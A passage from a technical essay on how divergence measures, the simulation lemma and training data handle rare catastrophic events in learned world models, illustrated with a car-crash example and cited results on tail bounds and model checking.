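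KL(R||Q) is the average of log(R/Q) under R. When the density of the model Q falls as x⁻⁴, log(1/Q) grows only as 4 log x, so KL(R||Q) can be finite with little more than a finite average of log C under R, where C is the loss. For example, if R(C > x) = 1/log² x for x above e, then under R the average of log C is 2 and the average of C is infinite, while KL(R||Q) is about 4.1. If the truth follows R on one trip in 410 and the model on the rest, its KL divergence from the model is therefore at most 0.01. Under this truth, a loss above one million has a probability of about 13 in a million, compared with 10⁻¹⁸ under the model, and the expected loss is infinite. The argument works for any heavy-tailed quantity, including an error in a reward.

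Shrinking ε doesn't help, because it only shrinks a. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) prove in *What's in a ball?* that, for a wide class of divergences, any heavier tail that exists at some finite distance from the model also exists at every smaller distance.

The problem is less severe for models with lighter tails. If the model's tail is exponential, log(1/Q) grows in proportion to x, so R must have a finite mean. The neighbourhood then contains tails of order 1/x², which have an infinite variance but a finite mean. The mean can hardly change. For an exponential model with mean 1, the highest expected loss at ε = 0.01 is about 1.15. The distribution Blanchet and Murthy construct in a proof for this case has a tail that falls as 1/(x log² x), just fast enough to keep the mean finite, although the proposition itself gives a tail of order 1/x, which would make the mean infinite.

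Distributions such as the lognormal have heavier tails than an exponential but lighter tails than a power law. Kruse and colleagues find none of the usual divergences satisfactory for them. Any KL neighbourhood of a lognormal includes distributions with infinite means. Divergences based on powers of P/Q are too restrictive, because the heaviest tails they admit are those of lognormals with a slightly larger variance. They therefore exclude power laws, even though a limited sample is seldom enough to distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Kruse and colleagues construct new divergences that lie between these two types.

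An infinite worst case is a problem only if the heavy tail is on the harmful side. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart (2025) consider a revenue that cannot fall below zero but may be enormous. They show that the lowest mean within a KL neighbourhood of the data is the least conservative estimate of the mean revenue that keeps the probability of overestimating below a set limit. The planner in this case is guarding against missing a rare windfall, and the most it can lose is finite. They note that if losses were heavy-tailed in both directions, the analysis would need at least one further assumption, such as a finite moment of an order above 1.

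### Heavier penalties on large ratios

Rényi divergences of order α above 1 often keep the mean finite. The bound of Dupuis and colleagues, p ≤ (q exp(D_α))^(1 − 1/α), suggests why. If q is x⁻ᵝ, the bound falls as x^(−β(α − 1)/α). Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst tail is a power law with the same exponent.

If the model has a tail index of 3 and the divergence has order 2, the worst-case tail index is 1.5. The expected loss is then still finite, but the variance may be infinite, even though it is 0.75 in the model. At order 10 the worst-case index is 2.7, so the variance is finite too. The radius ε changes only the constant in front of the power. The choice of order has to take account of the model's tail index, because at order 2 the mean is guaranteed to be finite only if that index is above 2.

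Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing the order so that the worst-case tail index matches the heavy-tailed end of the confidence interval for the fitted index. They try this on 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England, with order 2 and a radius of 0.05. The daily rainfall expected once in a century is 98.6 mm under the fitted model and 132 mm in the worst case. A harder test uses 2,000 simulated losses with a tail index of 1.1, with 50 added to every loss above 5. Standard extrapolation puts the 99.9th percentile far too low at most of the settings they try, while the worst-case bound stays above the true value. However, they chose the order knowing that the mean was finite, which an analyst may not know in practice.

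Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, find the worst tail for f-divergences in general, the family of sums Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)). They set the two-outcome distance equal to ε and let q go to zero. The result depends on whether f(t)/t grows without limit as t does. If so, p has to go to zero, the term for ordinary outcomes vanishes, and q f(p/q) ≈ ε remains, which gives

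p ≈ q f⁻¹(ε/q)

where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f for arguments above 1. For forward KL around a power law, this gives p ≈ ε/(β log x). For chi-square it gives half the model's index, just as Rényi divergence of order 2 does.

If f(t)/t instead levels off at some value M, p tends to a constant, which solves

M p + f(1 − p) = ε

The worst tail then does not decay to zero. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, belongs to this class. At ε = 0.01, in the scaling that Birghila and colleagues use, p tends to about 0.014. Their theorem does not cover total variation, whose f has a corner, but the largest p under that distance is q + ε, which tends to ε. Reverse KL behaves in the same way. Under any of these distances, however large a loss we choose, a true distribution in which about one trip in a hundred exceeds it still counts as close to the model.

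### Wasserstein distance and the Danish fire claims

For Wasserstein distance, Birghila and colleagues measure the distance between two losses y and z as |yˢ − zˢ|, where s is at least 1 and below the model's tail index. The largest possible P(C > x) then approaches

ε x⁻ˢ

as x grows. Raising a small probability from everyday losses to x costs about xˢ per unit of probability, so a budget of ε can move ε/xˢ. The model's own index drops out of the result.

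The table compares the distances for the model with index 3 at ε = 0.01. Under the model itself, a loss above 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹².

| Distance | Largest P(C > x) for large x | At x = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | constant | 0.014 |
| Total variation | constant | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | falls as 1/log x | 0.0005 |
| Wasserstein, s = 1 | falls as 1/x | 0.000001 |
| Rényi, order 2 | falls as x^(−1.5) | 0.0000001 |
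| Rényi, order 10 | falls as x^(−2.7) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Log-ratio | falls as x⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² |

Birghila and colleagues apply their results to 2,167 Danish fire-insurance claims of more than one million kroner each, from 1980 to 1990. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail, to the top 5 per cent of claims, those above 9.97 million kroner. The fitted index is 2.03, so the variance is only just finite. For Wasserstein distance they take s = 1.5 and a radius of 3.2, which is the distance between the fitted distribution and the data. They also use Hellinger divergence of order 2.86 with a radius of 0.01. Hellinger divergence changes the index in the same way as Rényi divergence, and this order lowers it to 1.32, the heavy-tailed end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

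They attribute the higher Wasserstein bound in their plots to its heavier tail, but under their formulas the Hellinger bound eventually has the heavier tail, because its tail exponent is 1.32 and the Wasserstein exponent is 1.5. In the fitted model, the probability that a claim exceeds 100 million kroner is about 0.0009. The asymptotic formulas raise it to about 0.0026 for Hellinger and 0.0032 for Wasserstein. Under the same formulas, the Hellinger bound is the higher of the two above around 280 million kroner.

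Both bounds lie only slightly outside the confidence intervals of the fit, which Birghila and colleagues take as a sign that the fitted model is good. That seems a little generous, because they matched the Hellinger order to the same confidence interval. Both radii also measure how far the fit is from the same 2,167 claims, so neither can reflect a kind of fire that did not happen in those eleven years.

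### A ceiling made of many distributions

With s = 1, a Wasserstein error of ε can raise the expected loss by no more than ε. This bound can't be derived by integrating the limit ε/x. The expected loss is the integral of P(C > x) over x, and the integral of 1/x diverges.

To see this, suppose that the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance between outcomes, so that |C(x) − C(y)| ≤ L d(x, y). Such a cost is *Lipschitz* with constant L. Pair each model outcome X with a real outcome Y. Then

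|E_P C − E_Q C| = |E[C(Y) − C(X)]| ≤ E|C(Y) − C(X)| ≤ L E[d(X, Y)]

This holds for every pairing, and under the best pairing the last average is the Wasserstein distance. Therefore

|E_P C − E_Q C| ≤ L × W(P, Q)

If the outcome is the loss itself and d is the difference between two losses, L is 1.

The two results are compatible because ε/x is an envelope. It is the highest P(C > x) in the neighbourhood at each x, and a different distribution reaches it at each x. The distribution that reaches it at x = 10,000 raises about one loss in a million to 10,000. This uses up the allowed distance of 0.01, so the same distribution cannot also raise any losses to 1,000,000.

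A single member of the neighbourhood can still have a heavier tail than the model. If losses follow the model except on one trip in a thousand, when they follow a power law with index 1.1 and mean 11, the resulting distribution is within 0.01 of the model and has infinite variance, but its mean is higher by less than 0.01. With KL around an exponential model, it is again a mistake to read the envelope as a single distribution. The envelope falls roughly as ε/x, which would imply an infinite mean, although no member has a mean above 1.15. With KL around a power law, the infinite mean does belong to a single distribution.

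The limit on the mean is of little use to a planner who cares mainly about the worst trips. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) examines the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes. If reality is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the model, this average can exceed the model's by at most ε divided by the fraction. In the example with index 3 and ε = 0.01, the average over the worst thousandth of trips is 15 in the model and at most 25 in reality. Over the worst millionth, it is 150 in the model and can be as high as 10,150 in reality. Adding 10,000 to each of the top millionth of losses produces the second figure and leaves the tail index at 3.

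Deo considers this too pessimistic and proposes fitting the model's tail to the largest observations, then using an f-divergence whose f grows faster than any power, such as e^(t−1) − t, so that the neighbourhood excludes heavier tails. In a simulation with index 3, this gives a worst case for the top 1 per cent of 1.1 times the true value, compared with 1.9 times for a chi-square neighbourhood of the same fitted model. A chi-square neighbourhood of a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives a supposed worst case of only 0.3 times the true value. A badly chosen tail in the model can evidently do more damage than a badly chosen distance. Deo's method depends heavily on the fitted index, because it assumes that the real tail is no heavier than the fitted one.

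In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023) use neither the fitted index nor the distance. They assume only that the density beyond some threshold is decreasing or convex, and add limits, estimated from the data, on probabilities and moments. They then compute the worst tail that satisfies these conditions. In their experiments, the bounds hold more often than those of standard extreme value methods, but are looser.

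### Cliffs

The Lipschitz bound requires a finite L, and the loss functions for many disasters don't have one. Suppose a road runs along a cliff, and the outcome of a trip is the car's position relative to the edge, in metres. The loss is 0 on the road and 1,000,000 over the edge. In the model the car always passes one centimetre inside the edge, and in reality it passes one centimetre outside. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.02, but the expected loss is 0 in the model and 1,000,000 in reality.

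If the loss rose steadily from 0 to 1,000,000 across a strip of width w, L would be 1,000,000/w. With ε at one centimetre, the expected loss could be wrong by up to 1,000 for a 10-metre strip and up to 10,000 for a 1-metre strip. For a one-centimetre strip the bound is 1,000,000, which is uninformative because no error could be larger. In the running example, the fast road's expected loss is 4 below the slow road's. With a one-metre strip, the model would have to be accurate to four micrometres to keep the error under that difference.

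A safety margin of d metres can substitute for a smooth cost function, because the earlier limit of ε/d on added crashes holds even though the cost jumps at the edge. But nothing makes a planner keep the margin if its cost function has no penalty for driving close to the edge.

The loss can also break the Lipschitz condition without any jump. If damage grows with the square of impact speed, a given error in speed matters more at higher speeds, and no single L is large enough for all of them. A Wasserstein-1 neighbourhood measured in speed then contains possible true distributions with infinite expected damage, for the same reason that it contained ones with infinite variance above. Measuring distance by the difference between squared speeds (s = 2 in Birghila and colleagues' notation) restores a finite L. In general, the distance between outcomes, or *ground metric*, has to grow at least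 as fast as the harm.

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) apply the bound to agents that plan with a learned model. They favour Wasserstein distance because it reflects how far off a prediction is. Suppose the state moves up or down by c₁ at random, but the model predicts that it moves up or down by c₂. If c₁ and c₂ differ at all, KL divergence is infinite and total variation is 1, while the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

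Their guarantee assumes that the model's one-step prediction is within ε of the truth for every state and action. It also assumes that the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance, and that one step of the dynamics stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most K. Here K can be the constant of the model or that of the environment, whichever is smaller. After n steps the prediction error is at most ε(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹), and the error in the value is at most

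γ K_R ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

provided K is below 1/γ. Asadi and colleagues point out that the reward need not be bounded, so the result covers losses with no upper limit. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the bound is 99 when the cost changes by 1 per metre. If the cost instead climbs to 1,000,000 within a metre, the bound is 99 million, which is almost the discounted cost of crashing at every step forever.

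Dynamics can also change abruptly between neighbouring states. In Asadi and colleagues' grid example, a wall can block a move from one cell but not from the next, so two neighbouring states end up two cells apart. K is then 2, and the guarantee on the value holds only for discount factors below one half. A companion paper, *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), relies on the value function being Lipschitz to connect Wasserstein distance with value-aware training, which penalises a model's errors according to their effect on value. This connection also weakens where the value changes abruptly.

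A designer can repair the ground metric by adding a fixed amount D to the distance between any two outcomes on opposite sides of the edge. The cost is then Lipschitz with a constant of at most 1,000,000/D, which is small when D is large. But a large D also makes the model harder to certify, as distances based on cost do, because any error in the probability of going over the edge adds D times that error to the Wasserstein distance. The designer also has to know where the edge is.

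## From one-step model error to the value of a policy

Developers usually measure a model's error over a single step, but a planner compares policies by their total reward over many steps. The bound by Asadi and colleagues relates one-step error in Wasserstein distance to error in that total, provided that rewards and dynamics change smoothly. The simulation lemma does the same for total variation without assuming smoothness, but it requires rewards to lie in a fixed range, which causes most of the trouble with catastrophes.

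### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the lemma in order to show that an agent exploring an unknown environment can learn to act nearly optimally in a reasonable number of steps. Take one fixed policy with known rewards r between 0 and 1, and suppose that in every state the total variation distance between the true next-state distribution P and the model's Q is at most ε. Write PV for the average of V over the next state when that state follows P, and QV for the average when it follows Q. A policy's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

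V_P = r + γPV_P and V_Q = r + γQV_Q

where V_P is the true value and V_Q the value in the model. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

V_P − V_Q = γ(P − Q)V_P + γQ(V_P − V_Q)

Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so shifting a probability of ε changes the average of V_P by at most ε/(1 − γ). If D is the largest value error in any state, the last term is at most γD. Hence D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore

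D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

If the model's expected rewards can also be wrong by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and an L1 error of 0.0001, which is a total variation of 0.00005, the bound is 0.495. The highest possible value is 100, so the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most half a per cent of that maximum.

This derivation charges the model with a fresh error of ε at every step, even for probability that has already gone astray, so the errors it counts can add up to more than the whole distribution. Lobel and Parr track how much the true and predicted state distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding up the discounted remainder gives

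D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is 0.493 in the example. The improvement matters more for larger errors. A forward KL of 0.01, the allowance in the earlier tables, permits a total variation of up to 0.071. The original lemma then gives a bound of 700 on a scale that ends at 100, while the tight version gives 87.5.

### Fitting a crash onto the reward scale

In the running example, each step is one trip, and costs are rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1. A crash, with a cost of 1,000,000, gets a reward of 0, and an uneventful trip with no cost gets 1. A trip on the slow road has a certain loss of 5, so its reward is 0.999995. In the model, always taking the fast road is worth 99.9999 and always taking the slow road is worth 99.9995. The lemma's error of 0.495 is more than 1,200 times the difference of 0.0004 between them.

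The designer could instead scale rewards to everyday costs, so that a reward of 0 means a loss of 10. The extra time on the slow road is then visible, but the crash lies far outside the range, so the lemma doesn't apply to it. To cover the crash, the designer has to multiply the bound by the true range of costs. The error in a policy's discounted cost can then be as large as 495,000, while the two roads differ by 400.

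Kearns and Singh list the upper limit on average payoffs among their "benign technical assumptions", and point out that adding a constant to every payoff can remove negative ones. This doesn't narrow the range of payoffs. The number of steps their algorithm needs also depends partly on the limit.

Part of the 495,000 comes from a pessimistic step in the proof, which assumes that misplaced probability leads to the worst possible future. One can avoid it by applying the equation for V_P − V_Q repeatedly to its own last term. The result is an exact formula, which Jamieson presents as the simulation lemma in slides for a University of Washington course:

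V_P − V_Q = γ(I − γQ)⁻¹(P − Q)V_P

P and Q are now the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the model's predicted visits to each state, discounted over time. Each visit contributes the error in the transition probabilities, weighted by the true value of the outcomes. If a crash costs 1,000,000 once and the car then returns to service, the outcomes differ in value by about 1,000,000. The lemma allows for a difference of 100 million, the discounted cost of crashing on every trip forever. Using 1,000,000 instead lowers the bound to 4,950.

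A model that omits a crash with a probability of 0.00005 per trip has an error of exactly this size. On the scale from 0 to 100, its estimate for the fast road is off by 0.005. In terms of cost, the planner accepts an expected discounted loss of 4,950 to save 500.

### Small hazards over many steps

Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no better bound is possible under the lemma's assumptions. In one process, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, at each step it falls with probability ε into a state with reward 0 and never returns. If the model is the process without the fall, the error that makes the bound tight is the omission of a rare, permanent disaster, which is the kind of error a safety engineer worries about.

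Suppose a car's true probability of falling is one in a million per step, and its controller takes ten steps a second. The chance that the car falls within n steps is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. The last column of the table follows from Lobel and Parr's formula for a fixed number of steps without discounting.

| Steps | Driving time | Chance of a fall by then | Expected share of total reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
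| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 63% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 83 hours | 95% | 68% |

In every row, the model assigns zero probability to a fall, although its one-step total variation error is at most one in a million.

Discounting hides most of this. With γ = 0.99 the fall lowers the discounted value by only 0.0099 out of 100, because nearly all of the danger lies beyond the steps that count. Kearns and Singh calculate how many steps a planner must consider before everything later is worth less than some amount η:

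(1/(1 − γ)) log(R_max/(η(1 − γ)))

where R_max is the largest reward or, equally, the largest cost. For γ = 0.99 and η = 1, this is 461 steps if R_max is 1 and 1,842 steps if R_max is 1,000,000. A car that lost 1,000,000 on every step after the first three minutes would therefore add less than 1 to the discounted cost.

A low γ gives the distant future very little weight, so a designer can raise it to make the later steps count. At γ = 0.999999, the one-in-a-million hazard halves the policy's value. But the original lemma's total-variation bound is then practically equal to the maximum value, so it rules out almost nothing.

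### Ratio distances and long-run values

Ratio-based distances can give bounds that don't depend on the discount factor. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, extends a 2003 result of this kind by Eilon Solan. Suppose that P and Q describe processes with N states, that the same transitions are possible in both, and that no transition probability differs between them by more than a factor of 1 + ρ. The logarithm of the smallest such factor is the one-step log-ratio distance. With values rescaled to a weighted average of rewards between 0 and 1, the two values differ by at most

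(1 + ρ)²ᴺ − 1

for every discount factor, and also in the limit as γ approaches 1.

The proof uses a classical formula by Freidlin and Wentzell, in which the discounted share of time that a process spends in a given state is a quotient of two polynomials in the transition probabilities. Both polynomials have degree at most N and no negative coefficients. If each probability is off by a factor of at most 1 + ρ, each polynomial is off by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)ᴺ, and the quotient by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)²ᴺ.

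The same argument removes the difficulty with reward scaling. The model's estimate of the time spent in the crash state is off by at most a known factor, so its estimate of the expected cost of crashes is off by at most the same factor, however large the cost of each crash. With 10 states and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 1.22. An expected cost of 1 in the model could be as high as 1.22 in reality, still well below the slow road's 5.

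The drawback is that the factor grows quickly with N. At ρ = 0.01 it reaches 2 with 35 states and 400 million with 1,000, and a learned world model may have far more states than that. Chatterjee gives a chain of states in which the error grows in proportion to N when the distance is small, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on N entirely.

Absolute closeness gives no such guarantee, even with two states. In Chatterjee's counterexample, one process never leaves its starting state, and a second leaves it for good with probability ε at each step. However small ε > 0 is, the long-run value of reaching the other state is 0 in the first process and 1 in the second. The ratio distance between them is infinite because the first process lacks a transition that the second has.

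Chatterjee considers it realistic to assume that the possible transitions are known, since engineers often know which variables a step can change and only have to estimate the probabilities. That may be true of a hand-built controller, but for a learned traffic simulator, the main uncertainty is whether it has left out a hazard.

As with forward KL, giving every transition a tiny positive probability avoids an infinite distance but doesn't solve the problem. If the permanent fall has a probability of one in a trillion per step in the model, the car is certain to fall eventually both in the model and in reality, so the infinite-run value is correct. Over a million steps, however, the risk of a fall is one in a million in the model and 63 per cent in reality.

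The ratio condition is also hard to verify from absolute errors. Chatterjee bounds ρ by the largest absolute error divided by the smallest positive transition probability. If that probability is one in a million, guaranteeing a ρ of at most 0.01 with this bound requires every transition probability to be accurate to within one in a hundred million.

Taking logarithms avoids a technical problem with ρ, which can violate the triangle inequality. Solan gave an example with transition probabilities of x, 2x and 5x, where x is small. Under ρ, the distances from x to 2x and from 2x to 5x are 1 and 1.5, which add up to 2.5, but the direct distance from x to 5x is 4. On a logarithmic scale, the two steps add up exactly to the direct distance.

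### Rare transitions and the knowledge of capable agents

One might hope to reason in the opposite direction, from an agent's good performance to the accuracy of the model it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, an outside observer can then compute an estimate p̂ of any transition probability p in the environment, with

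|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The absolute error shrinks in proportion to √p, so the relative error grows as 1/√p. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a transition with probability 0.5 can be recovered to within 0.075. For a transition with a probability of one in a million, the permitted error is 0.00015, or about 150 times p. To reduce that error to p, the agent would have to be competent at goals with more than two million sub-goals.

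The theorem does not cover rare events because of the method behind it. The observer has the agent bet on whether a transition with probability p will occur at most k times or more than k times in a given number of attempts. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent bets on no occurrences whenever p is below about 0.7 per cent. It therefore makes the same bets whether p is one in a thousand, one in a million or zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that whenever δ is above zero or n is finite, there can be low-probability transitions that the agent need not learn.

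*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and cannot see the whole state. The bound for random agents contains a term proportional to 1/n that doesn't shrink with p. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound permits an error of about 0.015 for the one-in-a-million transition, or 15,000 times p.

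Cifuentes also finds a more efficient estimator for deterministic agents, with an error that falls as log(n)/n. It uses the agent's choice between betting that the transition will occur once and betting that it will fail to occur n times in a row. If an optimal agent chooses the run of failures, the estimator sets p to zero. At n = 100 this happens to every transition with a probability below about 3 per cent, and a one-in-a-million transition gets a nonzero estimate only if n is at least 13.8 million. When the estimate is zero, the recovered model is close to the truth in absolute terms but lacks the rare transition, as in Chatterjee's counterexample.

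Richens and colleagues suggest extracting such models from capable agents to help check the safety of their plans. This seems promising for common transitions. In their experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But an average of absolute errors would barely change if the model left out a crash. The theorem also considers only whether the agent reaches its goals, so we cannot use it to determine what an agent must know to avoid a loss of 1,000,000.

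### Simulators built for the policies that will use them

If accuracy matters most in the states that policies visit, developers can collect data there. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, train a model before anyone has specified its task. Their version of the simulation lemma replaces the worst one-step error in any state with an average over the states that a policy visits in the model. To cover every later task, they consider the exploration policy that maximizes this average. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the loss from planning with the model is then at most 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation error under that policy. The multiplier is 39,600 at γ = 0.99, and limiting rewards to this range leads to the same scaling problem as before. Their method, WAKER, collects more data in environments where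 it estimates the model's error to be largest.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* starts from the error in value itself. It proposes choosing the model Q that minimises

max over policies π of |V_π(P) − V_π(Q)|

This objective counts an omitted crash in proportion to both its probability and its loss, so it gives catastrophes their full weight, at least when policies are judged by average loss. It also accounts for planners that exploit the model's mistakes. Minimising it directly would require searching through all policies, so the paper derives bounds that are easier to work with.

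One of these bounds multiplies the average total variation error on the training data by the largest possible reward and by a coverage constant κ. This constant is the largest ratio, over all policies and situations, of how often a policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If one in a million situations in the data is a fast approach to an icy bend, and some policy makes such an approach on one step in ten, κ is at least 100,000.

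To improve coverage, the paper trains an adversary whose reward at each step is the model's Wasserstein error. Developers then collect real data where the adversary goes, retrain the model and repeat. The paper proves that no policy's value error exceeds the adversary's highest possible total reward, multiplied by γ and by a Lipschitz constant for the value function.

In five simulated control tasks, the training data contained too few contacts, joint limits and other abrupt changes. The method reduced prediction error in these sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with maximum-likelihood training. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. This trade is sensible, but a developer who looked only at average accuracy would reject it. In a separate test, policies trained entirely in the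 method's simulators came close to the best real performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three.

None of these experiments involved an event as rare as the crash in the running example, and the adversary might well overlook one. If the model omits a crash that has a probability of one in 10,000 and lies 10 metres from ordinary outcomes, the adversary earns 0.001 per step for exposing the omission, but ten times as much for exposing a one-centimetre error in the car's position. Measuring distance by cost would reverse this preference, since the crash would then earn 100 per step. The crash would still have to appear in the data, though. The policy-training experiments used one million real steps for each method, which could easily miss a hazard of one in a million per step unless the adversary made it more frequent, and on a real road that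 would mean causing crashes.

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) studies this dilemma for an operator that runs many units, such as vending machines, and whose simulator may be out of date. It proves that no one can detect a change in an action's outcome from data in which no unit takes that action. If the untried action keeps improving while the operator sticks to the old policy, the accumulated loss grows with the square of elapsed time. But if nothing has changed and the action is worse, trying it reduces the operator's return, and unrestricted exploration can leave the operator in a state it cannot recover from.

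Their compromise is to experiment on a sample of units for a fixed period, within a budget for the expected loss. This suits vending machines, where a bad order costs a little money. But the operator computes the budget with the current simulator, and the proof that the budget limits the real loss applies only if the system has not changed. If the simulator assigns zero probability to a crash, the risk of a crash during an experiment doesn't count against the budget.

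## What training on data does with rare events

Developers train a world model by recording transitions and adjusting the model until its predictions fit them. The recordings may not contain a rare crash, and even if they do, the crash has little influence on the fit. A planner then tends to find the situations where the model's predictions are wrong.

### How many trips it takes to measure a crash rate

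If the probability of a crash on each trip is p, the chance that n independent trips include no crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. After n trips without a crash, a developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n.

In the running example, the fast road is worth taking only if p is at most five in a million, and the developer needs 600,000 crash-free trips to establish that p is that low. But even if the real rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one crash in 600,000 trips is 45 per cent. With one crash, the upper limit on p rises to 4.74/n, so the developer needs about 950,000 trips in total.

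Extending the test in this way weakens the guarantee. Suppose the true crash rate is just above five in a million. The developer checks after 600,000 trips, and extends the test to 949,000 after a first crash and to 1,259,000 after a second. Each check alone would wrongly pass the road 5 per cent of the time, but the chance that one of the three does so is 9.4 per cent. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, find the same fault in most published work on statistical model checking, which estimates from sampled runs how likely a system is to meet a specification. Those methods keep sampling until the result is precise enough, and use the full error allowance at every check. The paper instead uses confidence limits that hold at every sample size at once, and its tool still needs 50 times fewer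 samples on average than the previous best.

Measuring a crash rate takes far more data than showing that it is low. If the probability of a crash is p per trip, the number of crashes in n trips has mean np and standard deviation about √(np), so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). An error of 10 per cent requires 100 crashes, or 100/p trips, which is 100 million if p is one in a million. A log-ratio distance of 0.01 requires an error of 1 per cent, which takes ten billion trips. These figures are for an error of one standard deviation, and 95 per cent confidence takes nearly four times as many trips.

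A world model needs such an estimate for every situation and action. Suppose one trip in 1,000 includes a fast approach to an icy bend, and one such approach in 1,000 ends in a crash. Measuring the crash rate per approach to within 10 per cent takes 100,000 approaches. A developer could collect them from 100 million ordinary trips or make them deliberately on a test track.

### A known lower limit on probabilities

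Suppose the data contain no crash. If the model's crash probability q is zero, its log-ratio distance from the truth is infinite for every positive true probability p. If q is positive, the distance is infinite when crashes are impossible, and 6.9 when p is a thousandth of q. The same crash-free data can fit all these cases, so no training method can guarantee a small log-ratio distance from a finite sample alone. Total variation is less sensitive to such errors. An event that doesn't appear in n trips probably has a probability of at most a few times 1/n, and leaving it out adds no more than that to the distance.

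The developer can make the promise if they know a number p_min such that every transition has probability either zero or at least p_min. If p_min is one in a million, they can declare a transition impossible with 95 per cent confidence after three million attempts in which it never occurs. Estimating the other probabilities to within a relative error of ρ takes on the order of 1/(ρ² p_min) attempts at each action.

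*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses this assumption to estimate the chance that a system ever reaches a given state. An earlier algorithm could need to run simulations for longer than the age of the universe on a system with 12 states, while the new one often gives reasonably precise answers within minutes. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) estimates long-run average reward under the same assumption.

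Ashok and colleagues consider the assumption fairly light, since chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates and the standard benchmark models come with explicit probabilities. Traffic has neither known bounds nor explicit probabilities. A designer could assert that every relevant hazard has a probability of at least one in a billion, but no realistic amount of driving would confirm it. If the assertion is wrong, the omitted hazards can also add up. A thousand separate hazards at one in a billion each amount to one crash in a million trips.

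Kueffner and colleagues mostly assume that we know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. They write that without this knowledge or a value for p_min, guarantees about what eventually happens are impossible in general. Their example is a coin tossed forever. As in Chatterjee's two-state counterexample, the chance of eventually seeing heads jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as heads is possible, and no finite run of tails can rule out that heads is possible. The problem disappears over a limited number of steps, because a sufficiently unlikely transition then hardly changes the value. But when a crash subtracts 1,000,000 from the reward, the transition must be much less likely to have so little effect than when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

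### The crash's share of the loss

Suppose the data contain crashes at their true rate of one in 10,000, but a partly trained model gives them a probability of one in a million. World models commonly learn by minimising log-loss, the average of log(1/Q(x)) over the recorded outcomes. This average exceeds its lowest possible value by the forward KL. Crashes contribute 0.0001 × 13.8, or 0.0014, to the average, and correcting q would lower it by 0.00036. If the model also predicts camera images, with a log-loss of 1,000 per step, the improvement is about one part in three million.

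The training signal is correspondingly weak. If the model computes q as a logistic function of a single score, the average gradient with respect to that score is q − p, so the average upward push never exceeds p. The signal is also very uneven, because with batches of 1,000 trips, nine batches in ten contain no crash, and each of these lowers the score slightly. A model with ample capacity and training time still ends up with q close to the frequency in its data, but a smaller one may reduce its loss more by improving its images.

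Squared error weights an event by the square of its distance from the prediction. Suppose a crash leaves the car 10 metres from where the model expected it, and ordinary errors are about 10 centimetres. Then one crash in 10,000 trips contributes as much squared error as all the ordinary trips together. If the model predicts cost directly and its prediction for the crash is off by 1,000,000, the crash dominates, adding 0.0001 × 1,000,000², or 100 million, to the mean squared error. Targets this large can make training diverge, so developers compress them.

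DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, is an agent that trains its policy on trajectories imagined by its own world model. It compresses large numbers with the function

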